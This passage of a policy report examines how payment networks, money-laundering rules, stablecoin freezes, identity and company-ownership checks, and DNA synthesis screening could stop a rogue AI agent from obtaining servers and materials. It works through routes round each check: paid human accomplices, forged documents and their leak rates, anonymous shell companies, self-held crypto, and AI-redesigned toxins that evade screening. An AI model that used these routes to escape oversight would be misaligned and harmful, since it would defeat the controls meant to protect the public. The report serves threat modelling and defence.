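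Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases. When the researchers weighted each programme by the volume of spam advertising it, three banks in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Latvia accounted for over 95% of the total. This weighting reflects advertising rather than sales, so the banks' share of the money may have been different.

The banks were a chokepoint because they were both few and hard to replace. Web addresses were concentrated too, with almost 40% registered through a single company, but a seller could buy another for about a dollar and start using it within minutes. A new account for accepting card payments took at least five days to arrange and often weeks, and many banks would not serve such a business at any price. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks, the researchers saw only one bank they had not seen before.

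Renting a server is much more like registering a web address than opening a bank account, because an agent can do it in minutes with any of many companies.

The researchers proposed a fixed rule: US card issuers would decline online payments for certain kinds of goods whenever the seller's bank was on a list. Investigators would keep the list current by making test purchases, and they could probably add a bank faster than a seller could find a new one. The issuers already declined some online gambling payments in this way. The rule would have been a non-agentic check, but brand owners and card networks next tried a method that relied on people.

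### What happened when the accounts closed

The card networks' contracts prohibit the sale of goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. According to Krebs on Security (2012), when somebody complains about a sale, the network warns the seller's bank that it may face a fine. The bank investigates and can contest the complaint. If it doesn't contest the complaint, it must prevent further sales of that kind or pay fines that rise each time.

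McCoy and colleagues used a wave of such complaints as a natural experiment. Over about two years, they attempted 676 orders with 40 programmes (25 selling medicines and 15 selling software), and 429 succeeded. Brand owners and financial companies supplied the dates of roughly 170 complaints against more than 25 of the programmes. In all but a few cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

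The researchers then looked at what happened when they next bought from the same programme, comparing 48 accounts that had received complaints with 185 that had fallen out of use without a complaint.

| Next purchases from the programme | Software, no complaint (44 accounts) | Software, complaint (16) | Medicines, no complaint (141) | Medicines, complaint (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) |
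| Went through a different bank | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) |
| Never succeeded again | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) |

Complaints clearly pushed programmes out of their banks. Across medicines and software, programmes moved to another bank after 69% of the accounts that received complaints, compared with 45% of the others. But they stopped selling only slightly more often, after 21% of the accounts with complaints and 18% of those without. Medicine sellers stopped less often after accounts with complaints than after other accounts. Software sellers stopped more often, but their share would have fallen to the usual level if just three of the 16 cases had ended differently.

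The sellers' messages from the time are more persuasive than the table. According to slides by Savage (2013), one of the study's co-authors, the main complainant was Microsoft, which began complaining in November 2011. On 20 November one programme told its advertisers that its accounts had suddenly been frozen. Two days later another wrote that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for a new one. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the software programmes had closed, although the researchers later made some successful purchases.

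McCoy and colleagues attribute the result to persistence. The campaign covered every software programme and targeted each new account, so a bank that accepted one of these sellers could expect trouble almost at once. Complaints about medicines were less consistent, and the medicine trade was larger and more profitable. Luck also helped, because a Latvian bank that served many software sellers was caught up in a banking crisis in the same month.

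Having to change banks hurt a seller even when its sales resumed. The old bank could keep money it had held back against refunds, in many cases more than $1 million, and the seller lost income while it searched for a new bank. This is the denial by delay and higher prices described earlier for an agent. Visa also made replacement banks harder to find by requiring, from June 2011, that any bank signing new high-risk online sellers have $100 million in equity capital.

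The study is also limited because it covers only Visa and the brand owners chose their targets. Some orders may also have failed because a programme recognised the researchers. The campaign relied on test purchases to reveal which bank a seller used, but McCoy reported in a 2016 talk that the sellers' payment processors were screening for these purchases. Investigators therefore had to keep adapting, which a fixed list cannot do by itself.

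### Selling by card and paying by card

Sellers who advertised through spam depended on strangers who wanted to pay by card. In earlier research on a large online pharmacy, McCoy and others found that card payments made up over 95% of its revenue. Some software sellers that lost their merchant accounts tried PayPal and Bitcoin, reportedly without success, because their customers wouldn't switch. Sellers therefore needed a bank that would accept them as merchants, and few banks would.

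A rogue agent that rents a server is the customer, so it needs only one means of payment that one seller accepts. The seller's bank has approved a cloud company and has no reason to know who that company's customers are. The agent also doesn't advertise anything, so investigators can't expose its account by placing an order.

The spam evidence does apply to an agent that earns its money by selling to the public, honestly or not. A processor that serves high-risk sellers might charge 10% of revenue, according to McCoy and colleagues, and commonly holds back another 10% for 90 to 180 days. If a processor applied those terms to the agent that earns $36 a day and spends $34, the agent would receive $28.80 a day and lose $5.20. Its $300 would run out on day 58, a month before it could recover any of the money held back, even though nobody had refused to do business with it.

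An agent can avoid this if someone pays it in crypto. Fewer people would do this than have cards, but a small agent needs only a few customers. Whether the payment chokepoint works therefore depends on how the agent gets its money. An agent selling fake medicines online would be vulnerable, but one funded by a single crypto theft would not, because it would need neither customers nor a merchant account.

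### How little money-laundering controls intercept

Banks have a second reason to refuse payments. Almost every country requires them to identify customers, watch transactions and report suspicious activity, to stop criminals from passing off their proceeds as honest income. These controls are much broader than the campaign against spam sellers, and their measured results are poor.

Pietschmann and Walker estimated in a 2011 report for the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking*, that about $1.6 trillion in criminal money was available for laundering in 2009. They judged that authorities seize and freeze probably around 0.2% of the proceeds laundered through the financial system, which would be $3.2 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes a later estimate by Ronald Pol, a researcher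 on financial crime, that about $3 billion is intercepted out of $3 trillion, or 0.1%. Pol also put the cost of compliance at more than $300 billion a year, a hundred times the sum recovered. The two estimates imply nearly the same amount seized, but Pol's percentage is lower because he assumed a larger pool of criminal money.

A figure for Europe is somewhat higher. interest.co.nz reports that Europol put the share intercepted there at 1.1% in 2016.

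All these estimates rest on weak data. Pietschmann and Walker ask readers to treat theirs with caution, and Pol concedes in *Anti-money laundering* (2020) that the data are poorly validated and that the findings "cannot be definitive". But only an enormous error would change the conclusion. For $3.2 billion to be 10% of the criminal money available, the total would have to be $32 billion, a fiftieth of the 2009 estimate.

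More recent assessments are also critical. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the American regime complicated and expensive and write that it "seems far from effective", though they note that its effect is hard to measure. El Khoury (2026), in *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*, a book review by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, observes that illicit finance still amounts to roughly 2 to 5% of world output after decades of effort. The controls could have had an effect even if this share stayed constant, because it might have grown without them.

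Official evaluations provide little evidence on whether anti-money-laundering checks work. Countries evaluate one another through the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the standards, and its regional partners. Governments submit counts of suspicious-activity reports, prosecutions and confiscations, and the evaluators largely assume that the preventive checks work. According to *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (Ferwerda, 2018), a more basic problem is that officials disagree about what the policy is supposed to achieve.

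The 0.2% is an interdiction rate. *Uncomfortable truths*, a paper on the same controls, defines this as the proportion of criminal funds that authorities seize or forfeit. It doesn't measure how often a bank's checks succeed. When a bank refuses to open an account, no money changes hands and nothing is added to the seizure figures, so banks could turn away every rogue agent that applied without changing the rate. The rate also leaves out criminals who gave up, waited longer or paid someone a large fee to move their money.

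The rate is low partly because money-laundering rules mostly require banks to report suspicious payments to a government office, and in most cases the payment can still go through. An investigator may read the report months later or not at all, and by then an agent with $300 would have spent the money.

Money launderers, like the companies that evade chip export controls, start with names and associates that an agent lacks. Their success is good evidence that bank controls will fail to stop an agent with a capable accomplice, but weak evidence that they will fail to stop an agent acting alone.

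Seizure alone would barely reduce an agent's income. If authorities took 0.2% of the $36 it earns each day, it would lose about 7 cents, compared with the $3.60 it would pay in fees to the high-risk processor.

### Crypto that no company holds

A bank can freeze an account because it keeps the record of who owns what. Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that cryptocurrency removes this point of control. An agent that holds its own private key can send coins without a company's approval, and ordinarily nobody can stop or reverse the transfer. The ledger shows an address derived from the key, with no name attached.

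Marino and Juels accept that some control remains where crypto connects to the ordinary economy. Exchanges can require proof of identity before converting coins into dollars. Companies that hold customers' keys for them, in what are called custodial wallets, can refuse transfers much as a bank would. Stablecoin issuers can block addresses and in some cases confiscate the stablecoins held there.

Of these controls, the stablecoin freeze comes closest to giving someone a bank's power over a self-held wallet. A stablecoin is a program on the blockchain, and its issuer can build a block list into it. Once the issuer adds an address to the list, the program rejects every attempt to move the tokens held there, whatever country the holder is in and whatever software it uses. The freeze covers only that issuer's token. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so nobody can keep such a list for them.

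The amount a freeze catches depends on how fast the issuer acts. Suppose the agent holds its $300 in a stablecoin, earns nothing and spends $34 a day. A freeze would catch $266 after one day, $62 after a week and nothing after nine days. A transfer takes seconds or minutes, but a freeze requires somebody to notice the agent, find its address and persuade the issuer to act. Freezing therefore works better against a large stolen hoard kept in one place than against money an agent spends as it comes in.

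Cryptocurrency ledgers are public, so anyone who knows one of an agent's addresses can follow its payments without the court order that bank records may require. But Marino and Juels argue that it may be hard to tell whether an address belongs to an agent or a person. Issuers also usually need a reason to freeze funds, such as a theft report or a legal order. An agent that earns a little money and buys a server with it may give nobody a reason to complain.

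Marino and Juels cite the continued popularity of stablecoins with money launderers as evidence that freezing has limits. They don't say how much issuers have frozen or how long it took, and the inference has the same weakness as the interdiction rate. Criminals may keep using a token even if its issuer freezes much of their money. A stronger argument is that a person must first decide to freeze a particular address, so freezing can't stop the first payment from an address that nobody suspects.

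Payment controls could also target sellers. A company that rents out servers pays for electricity, staff and chips mostly in ordinary money, so if it accepts crypto, it will probably need an exchange or a payment processor to convert its earnings. Those firms could refuse to serve it unless it identifies its customers, much as Visa put pressure on the spam sellers' banks. This would work best if few processors served such companies and a replacement took weeks to arrange. Marino and Juels point out that the need for exchanges may shrink as more businesses use stablecoins directly.

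The law also puts its duties on intermediaries. Allen and colleagues describe 2013 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, that counts people who exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who only use it. An exchange must therefore identify its customers, while someone who spends coins from their own wallet has no such duty. The US GENIUS Act, passed in July 2025, brings stablecoin issuers under bank secrecy law and requires them to be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. It takes effect by January 2027.

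European rules have required crypto companies to pass on the names of payer and payee since the end of 2024. For transfers above €1,000 to or from a self-held wallet, the company must also check whether its customer controls the wallet. A $90 payment is too small to trigger this check, just as small orders were below the proposed thresholds for compute.

### Payment systems built for software agents

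Companies have begun building ways for agents to pay because many customers want agents that can complete purchases. These payment systems differ in what counts as permission to spend.

Visa and Mastercard both announced products in April 2025 that let an agent shop on behalf of a consumer whose bank has already identified them. The network replaces the card number with a substitute code meant for that agent, and the consumer limits what the agent may buy. If the agent misbehaves, the consumer or the bank can cancel the code without cancelling the card. A rogue agent can't get such a code on its own, because a cardholder would have to enrol the agent.

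The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced with a group of payment companies in 2025, records a user's permission in a signed document called a mandate. If the user is present, they sign for the exact basket of goods. Otherwise, the agent relies on a mandate the user signed earlier, which might allow it to buy two concert tickets for up to $200. The seller and the payment company can check the signature before accepting the order.

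A signature proves only that someone with the right key gave permission. AP2 works with cards and stablecoins. A bank has identified the person behind a card, but a self-held wallet supplies no name, so any identity check has to come from whoever issued the user's credentials.

x402, a standard for charging agents in stablecoins, lets an agent pay without any person being involved. The agent requests data or a service from a website, and the site replies with a price and an address to pay. The agent signs a payment with its wallet key and repeats the request. The site, or a company working for it, checks the signature and the balance, collects the money and delivers the data or service. The standard doesn't require an account or an identity check, though a site can add its own identity check and the stablecoin's issuer can still block the wallet.

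Owners can also put fixed limits on an agent's wallet. In one case that Marino and Juels describe, an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send someone a $100 tip and instead sent tokens worth $450,000. A rule refusing any transfer above $1,000 would have stopped it, as would a wallet that needs two signatures, one of them from a person. Marino and Juels recommend research into both measures, and into stablecoin platforms that require human approval for payments that look unusual. The first two measures protect an owner from an agent's mistakes, but they don't restrict a rogue agent that creates a second wallet and finds somebody to pay into it.

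For now, most sellers of servers and model access want a card, so an agent with only a crypto wallet must buy from the minority that don't, and may have to pay more. Allen and colleagues find that crypto still lacks significant traction in payments, and they ask its supporters to show with figures that it serves agents better than conventional systems do. They see promise in its low fees and in the fact that it doesn't require a human owner. The second advantage would also make crypto useful to a rogue agent.

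## Proving identity: people, companies and software agents

Banks issue cards only to people who have proved their identity, and some sellers of servers and model access also require proof. These companies want to tie each account to a person who is accountable for its use. A rogue agent that passes such a check, or finds an accomplice to pass it, can buy much of what ordinary customers buy.

### The identity, its holder and whoever is acting

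Suppose the agent with $300 pays a woman called Maria $50 to open a cloud account. The cloud company's software first confirms that her identity exists by checking that her driving licence looks genuine in a photo and that her name and date of birth appear in official records. It then confirms that the identity belongs to Maria by comparing her selfie with the photo on the licence and looking for signs that a live person is in front of the camera. The company opens the account, and Maria gives the agent the password.

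The company correctly accepted the licence and the face, which were both real, so better forgery detection would have changed nothing. But it doesn't know whether the account holder is the one acting, because it stopped checking once the account was open. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, advises organisations to treat a valid log-in as evidence that somebody controls the account. The log-in doesn't prove that a human performed the action.

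Unlike Maria, an accomplice may not know what they are doing. *Threats and Security Considerations*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a person who sends identity documents to somebody posing as a possible employer. NIST suggests sending a notice to the applicant's confirmed address after each check, training staff to recognise signs of coercion, and offering checks in person. A notice would alert someone who had been tricked, but it wouldn't help against a willing accomplice like Maria, who would be expecting it.

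The company could also repeat the face check, for instance before any large order. Maria can pass it every time, but the agent has to wait until she is available and may have to pay her for each selfie. She also has more time to wonder what she is involved in.

An AI agent without a human accomplice has no licence or face to show an identity check, so it would need forgeries. Its chances of passing depend on how often the checks accept them.

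### How often document and face checks fail

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) revised the US government's standard for identity checks. One chapter, NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, limits how often the automated parts of these checks may fail. The same year, the US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally and set its own threshold and a stricter goal for each measure.

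| What the software decides | Highest leak rate NIST allows | Highest false alarm rate NIST allows | Homeland Security's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the document is genuine | 10% | 10% | 2 of 7 products met the leak-rate threshold |
| Whether the face matches the document | 0.01% | 1% | 10 of 16 met every threshold |
| Whether a live person is present | Under 7% | None set | 4 of 18 met the leak-rate threshold |
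| Whether somebody has forged the image or video | None set | None set | No separate test |

The document checks did worst. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the department used identity documents from Maryland and California, along with forgeries that its investigators' laboratory helped to supply. One product refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries. Only one product met the thresholds on every measure. The vendor Microblink says that this product was its own, and that it accepted 0.88% of forgeries and refused 3.15% of genuine documents.

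Out of 1,000 forgeries, one product on the market would accept 138 and another about 9. A company that already checks documents may be able to catch most of the forgeries it now misses by changing supplier, but it would need to know which supplier is which, and the department published the results under code names.

NIST's 10% limit looks lenient compared with the better product's error rate. The limit comes from an earlier round of tests on 12 document products, after which Homeland Security recommended choosing products with error rates below 10%, according to Biometric Update. The department withheld the detailed results to avoid helping fraudsters, but Biometric Update reports that an official described the error rates as "quite large".

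The limit seems to reflect what a decent product could manage at the time more than what a seller of dangerous goods would want.

Face matching was much more accurate. The test had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five of the 16 products met all the goals, which included a leak rate below 0.01%, but three failed to recognise the rightful holder more than half the time. The median product made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor had a similar demographic background to the holder, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Shufti, one of the five successful vendors, says it made 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or one in 5,000.

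Face-matching software also has to check that a live person is present, because a photograph or mask can match too. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports results for 18 products that make this check. Six asked the user to do something, such as move, and three of those met the department's threshold for catching fakes. The other twelve required no action from the user, and only one of them met the threshold. It missed 1.7% of fakes and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real people. One of the 18 products caught every fake but rejected about 6% of real people.

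These figures come from fakes shown to a camera. An attacker can also feed forged video into the connection between the phone and the company's server, and NIST warns that every kind of remote check is vulnerable to this in some way. Companies must look for signs of such tampering and test their software on known forgeries, but NIST sets no maximum error rate. It requires vendors' results on documents and faces to be public, while a company has to show its error rates on forged media only to business customers who ask. The public therefore has much less information about the forgeries an AI agent is best equipped to make.

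NIST also recommends that people review the software's decisions, and it requires a staff member on a video call to ask the applicant to make random movements.

The laboratory figures may overstate what a forger could achieve against a real service, because a service can combine document checks with other fixed checks. NIST requires a search of death records and recommends checking how long a phone number has been in use and whether many applications come from one device. The figures may also understate the risk, because the department tested documents from only two states and forgers improve. The best public estimate of the leak rate for a single forged document is between 1% and 14%, and any company can get the lower end of that range by buying one of the better systems.

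### Buying a company by email

An agent could also present itself as a business. A shell company has a legal identity but no staff or trade of its own. It can hold a bank account and sign contracts, and in many countries anyone can set one up online within days for a few hundred dollars. Most shell companies have lawful uses. International rules set by the Financial Action Task Force require that authorities be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice, this depends on whether corporate service providers, the firms that form companies for clients, ask those clients for identity documents.

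In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether the firms ask for proof of identity. They sent 7,466 emails in the names of 21 invented consultants to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant claimed to want a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what documents he would have to supply. If a firm's answer left that unclear, the researchers wrote again.

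The researchers assigned the emails at random. In the baseline version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In another, he came from a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan or Guinea, and worked in government procurement. In a third, he was a citizen of a country that banks associate with terrorist finance and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Two people coded every reply separately. A firm counted as following the rules only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo identity document.

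Among the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. The next table gives results for the international sample, which included only 63 American firms.

| Response, as a share of emails sent | Baseline (1,118 emails) | Corruption risk (429) | Terrorism risk (425) | Offer to pay extra (381) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a company with no documents | 8.7% | 8.9% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
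| Wanted documents, but not certified ones | 16.5% | 14.0% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| Wanted certified photo identification | 18.9% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 14.2% |
| Refused | 11.1% | 8.4% | 10.1% | 12.3% |
| Did not reply | 44.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 49.9% |

An apparently corrupt official was as likely as a Norwegian consultant to get an offer that required no documents, and less likely to be asked for certified ones. Findley and colleagues calculate that, to get an offer without documents, a customer would have to approach an average of 11.5 firms as the Norwegian consultant (the baseline), 11.3 as the apparently corrupt official and 18.5 as the customer with signs of terrorist finance. Even sending 19 emails would be little obstacle to software that can write them in seconds.

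Some firms may have stayed silent out of caution. To test this, the researchers sent firms that had never replied a harmless follow-up asking only whether they were still in business. Over 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But firms ignored the riskier customers more often, by 9 percentage points for corruption and 13 for terrorism. Because the emails were assigned at random, the customer's profile probably caused the difference, which suggests that some firms noticed the warning signs and chose not to reply.

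Reminding firms of the international rule made almost no difference. In the separate American sample, however, mentioning that the US tax authority enforces disclosure cut the share of emails that drew an offer requiring no documents from 11.1% to 7.6%. Standards in that sample were very low to begin with, as only 10 of its 1,722 firms asked for certified identification and 41.5% of those that replied asked for nothing. In an earlier project, one provider had told the researchers that it took no information and so had none to give.

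Enforcement seems to explain the better results too. A customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to find one that asked for no identification, compared with about 8 in rich countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered to work without it. Findley and colleagues credit governments that license providers, require them to collect documents and audit whether they do. Poorer countries also did better than rich ones, which suggests that the check is inexpensive to run. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues analysed 1,639 firms in 176 countries and found the same weakness in rich countries.

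The experiment is unusually close to an AI agent's situation because the customer did not exist and did all his business by email. But the researchers stopped once they had an answer and never bought a company. A shell company needs a bank account to pay for a server by card, and the bank must also ask who owns the company. The emails date from 2011 and 2012, so the original percentages are better evidence of how a rule fails than of how often it fails today. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round in 2020 and 2021, which brought the total to more than 12,000 approaches.

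### Remote workers under stolen names

North Korea has placed thousands of skilled IT workers in remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for its government. US employers check whom they hire, and US law bars them from hiring these workers. The resulting prosecutions show how people help others use false identities on a large scale.

Christina Chapman, from Arizona, helped such workers get jobs by filling in identity forms and keeping their employers' laptops at her home, so that the workers seemed to be in the United States. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* reports 68 stolen identities and 311 deceived businesses, all but two of them American. Chapman charged the workers $176,850, according to Fortune (2025).

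A second scheme ran from about 2021 until October 2024. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the scheme used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, many of them among the 500 largest in the country. It brought in over $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damage. Kejia Wang managed at least five helpers who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. He and Zhenxing Wang also set up shell companies with no employees or business, of the kind that Findley and colleagues had been offered. Banks accepted these companies as customers, and their accounts received millions of dollars from the employers.

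The helpers' pay gives a rough idea of what an accomplice costs. The six American helpers in the Wang case received nearly $700,000, or about 14% of the revenue, while Chapman charged about 1%. The agent in our example earns $36 a day and spends $34. If it gave an accomplice 14% of its earnings, it would keep about $31 a day and run out of money in a little over three months. At 1%, it would pay 36 cents a day and still cover its costs.

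Neither case shows how often identity checks fail, because prosecutors count the employers that hired a worker under a false name and nobody has counted those that turned one away. The workers were also capable people backed by a government, whereas an agent would have to find and persuade its own helpers. But the helpers in these cases worked for money, which an agent can offer, and the Justice Department says such schemes also use people who don't know what they are part of.

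Investigators, not identity checks, broke up these schemes, and it took them years. In the Wang case, federal agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and other devices. In a later nationwide action, according to the Justice Department, authorities searched 29 known or suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states and seized 29 financial accounts.

The law can punish human accomplices even when it can't punish an agent. Kejia Wang was sentenced to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to seven years and eight months. Oleksandr Didenko, who sold stolen identities that workers used at 40 US companies, received five years, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince received 18 months each, and Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop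 Farms* describes them as the seventh and eighth laptop farm operators imprisoned in 2026. When a willing accomplice passes an identity check, there is still a record of her name. The prospect of prison may lead other potential accomplices to ask for more money or refuse, but it doesn't deter people who think they are helping an employer.

### What software can prove about itself

More and more customers want software to shop, book and fill in forms for them, so a seller can't simply refuse every program. A know-your-agent check is meant to show the seller who operates an agent, what it may do and who can revoke that permission. In Loosemore's description, the seller first checks the operator's digital signature, and turns the agent away if there isn't one. The seller then checks that the user's permission covers this exact action and that nobody has cancelled it. Finally, the seller applies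 its own limits, such as a spending cap, and sends the user a receipt.

The payment systems described earlier already do parts of this, and companies are trying to make the parts work together. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Ant International, a payments company, began working with Visa and Mastercard in September 2026 on a common way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents. Recognition helps lawful agents get served, but it gives sellers no information about programs that never requested it.

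Such a program may look like a human customer. Loosemore points out that some agents work inside a customer's own browser or phone, so the seller receives the same log-in and device signals as it would from the customer. Analysing behaviour can sometimes suggest that a machine is clicking, but it can't show whether the customer sent the machine. He therefore plans both for a future in which agents identify themselves as agents and for one in which many don't.

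Personhood credentials let people prove that they are not software. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues set out the idea in *Personhood credentials* (2024). A trusted issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. The holder can then use cryptography to show a website that they have one, without revealing who they are or letting websites link their visits. The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to turn up in person or break modern cryptography.

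A person can still lend a credential to an agent. The limit of one credential per person makes this hard on a large scale, because an agent would need a hundred accomplices to open a hundred accounts on a website that allows one per credential. But the privacy that protects lawful users also protects accomplices. A website that never learned Maria's name can't give it to the police, so the threat of prison deters much less.

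Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, proposed in 2026 that agents should have permanent identifiers, much as American children get Social Security numbers. An agent working for someone would carry an identifier traceable to that person. A self-sovereign agent, meaning one with no human behind it, would have an identifier too. If it committed crimes, companies could refuse to deal with it and freeze its assets, while self-sovereign agents that obeyed the law could continue to do business. Ball opposes banning all self-sovereign agents because he thinks a ban would push the harmless ones into crime. He would allow anonymous speech, but not anonymous access to large-scale computing or anonymous orders for synthetic DNA.

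It is hard to decide what counts as the same agent, because software can be copied. A child can't start again with a second Social Security number, but if a blacklisted agent can register again, the blacklist achieves little. Ball suggests that an identifier might instead belong to a whole model or family of models, so that enough crimes by some copies would bar all the independent ones. This would stop agents from escaping a ban by registering again, but it would punish copies that had done nothing wrong, and sellers would still need a way to verify which model they were dealing with. Ball says that nobody is close to building the system and that he doesn't know who should.

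| Check | What it proves | An agent that presents nothing | An agent that borrows a real credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face check | A particular person applied | Cannot finish the application | Passes under the accomplice's name |
| Company ownership check | A company exists and has named owners | Passes only if the provider doesn't ask | Passes as the accomplice's company |
| Know-your-agent check | A known operator runs the agent and a user permitted the action | Turned away where signatures are compulsory; otherwise may pass as a customer | Passes within the permission until somebody cancels it |
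| Personhood credential | Some person holds it | Turned away where the credential is compulsory | Passes as an unnamed person |
| Permanent agent identifier | Which agent is acting, and its record | Turned away only if sellers insist on one | Passes on another agent's record until that one is blacklisted |

Whether sellers require a credential therefore matters at least as much as how well the credential works. Banks already require one, and Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, observes that software can't become a customer in regulated finance until it has gone through account opening, identity checks and a decision about who is liable. Many cryptocurrency platforms have no such step.

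Loosemore recommends limiting the action itself when an agent presents no evidence, or somebody else's. A cloud company might let any new account rent one small machine and ask the account's owner to confirm a larger order through a separate channel. A stranger whose account the agent had taken over would refuse, but Maria would agree, leaving only the cap to restrain the agent.

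## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A company that makes DNA to order has to read the whole order before it can fill it, so it can check the product as well as the customer, whereas a company that rents out chips usually can't see what its customers run on them. DNA carries information as a sequence of four chemical units, called nucleotides, written A, C, G and T. A customer uploads a sequence, pays, and later receives a tube of matching DNA. Most orders are for ordinary research, such as vaccines and diagnostic tests. A few sequences come from dangerous viruses or code for toxins, and a supplier can refuse to make them.

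Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call synthesis a key choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) An AI agent can copy a published sequence or design a new one without anyone's permission, but it can't make the molecule on a rented server.

### Two checks on one order

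In the first check, software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. The 2024 US framework asked suppliers to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

A match doesn't prove that an order is dangerous, because a gene from a harmless bacterium can closely resemble one from a dangerous relative. US government guidance from 2010 proposed that software check only the closest match among known sequences and flag the order if that match belongs to a regulated organism. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening association, preferred instead to have a person read all the matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.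 The government acknowledged scientists' criticism of its rule but said it would be difficult to write clear criteria for when a person should take over.

The closest-match rule is a non-agentic check in the strict sense, and is cheap and consistent. In the consortium's method, the software finds candidates and a biologist judges them, so the total cost rises with every order.

The second check is whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the sequence. Maria, the accomplice from the cloud example, would pass an identity check. But a careful supplier would also ask where she works, what the DNA is for and who is responsible for safety there, so she would need a laboratory or a convincing story about one.

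How closely a supplier checks a customer depends on the sequence ordered. An order that matches a dangerous sequence calls for the most thorough check. Under the 2024 framework, a supplier could exempt some sequences that technically counted as sequences of concern but posed no known risk, and it did not then have to establish that the customer was legitimate.

After a match, the software holds the order for a member of staff to review. If she concludes that the match is harmless, she can release the order. Otherwise she can ask the customer for evidence, such as approval from their institution's biosafety committee, and then fill or refuse the order. If she still has doubts, she can report the order to the authorities. Staff therefore decide most of the refusals, but they review only the orders that the fixed check flags. A rogue agent with no institution might give up when first asked for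 evidence, which would count as denial even without a formal refusal.

### What happened when researchers tested the software

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., October 2025) reports how well screening software recognises proteins that AI has redesigned. Genes code for proteins, and many toxins are proteins. The software largely works by looking for similarity to known sequences, so the researchers wanted to know whether it would still recognise a dangerous protein after its sequence had been changed.

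According to heise online's *Study*, researchers used freely available AI tools to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested four commercial screening systems on them. The systems missed thousands. The researchers then worked with the software's makers on an update, and companies were using it before the paper appeared. The updated systems caught on average about 97% of the variants that were most likely, based on computer predictions, to still work like the original proteins.

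"Thousands" out of 75,000 is too vague to give a useful percentage, and the count is a poor measure of danger because many of the variants would probably do nothing. The figure that matters for safety is the 3% still missed among the variants most likely to work, but it is a prediction because the whole study took place on computers. As the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out, the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous.

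The updated software still relies on a sequence resembling something already on a list. One outside scientist told the Science Media Centre that the harder problem is predicting which newly created proteins will be dangerous. Design tools are moving toward making new biological designs. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published the genomes of 16 working viruses that an AI had designed. These viruses infect only bacteria and may help in developing treatments. According to IDT, a large DNA supplier, the study's recommendations include continuously testing the software against new variants.

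### What happened when researchers placed orders

The other test used real orders. In October 2023, with the FBI's approval, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) placed orders with 38 suppliers for DNA encoding fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. The buyer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research. Kevin Esvelt (2024), who led the team, told a US Senate committee that 36 of the 38 suppliers shipped the DNA.

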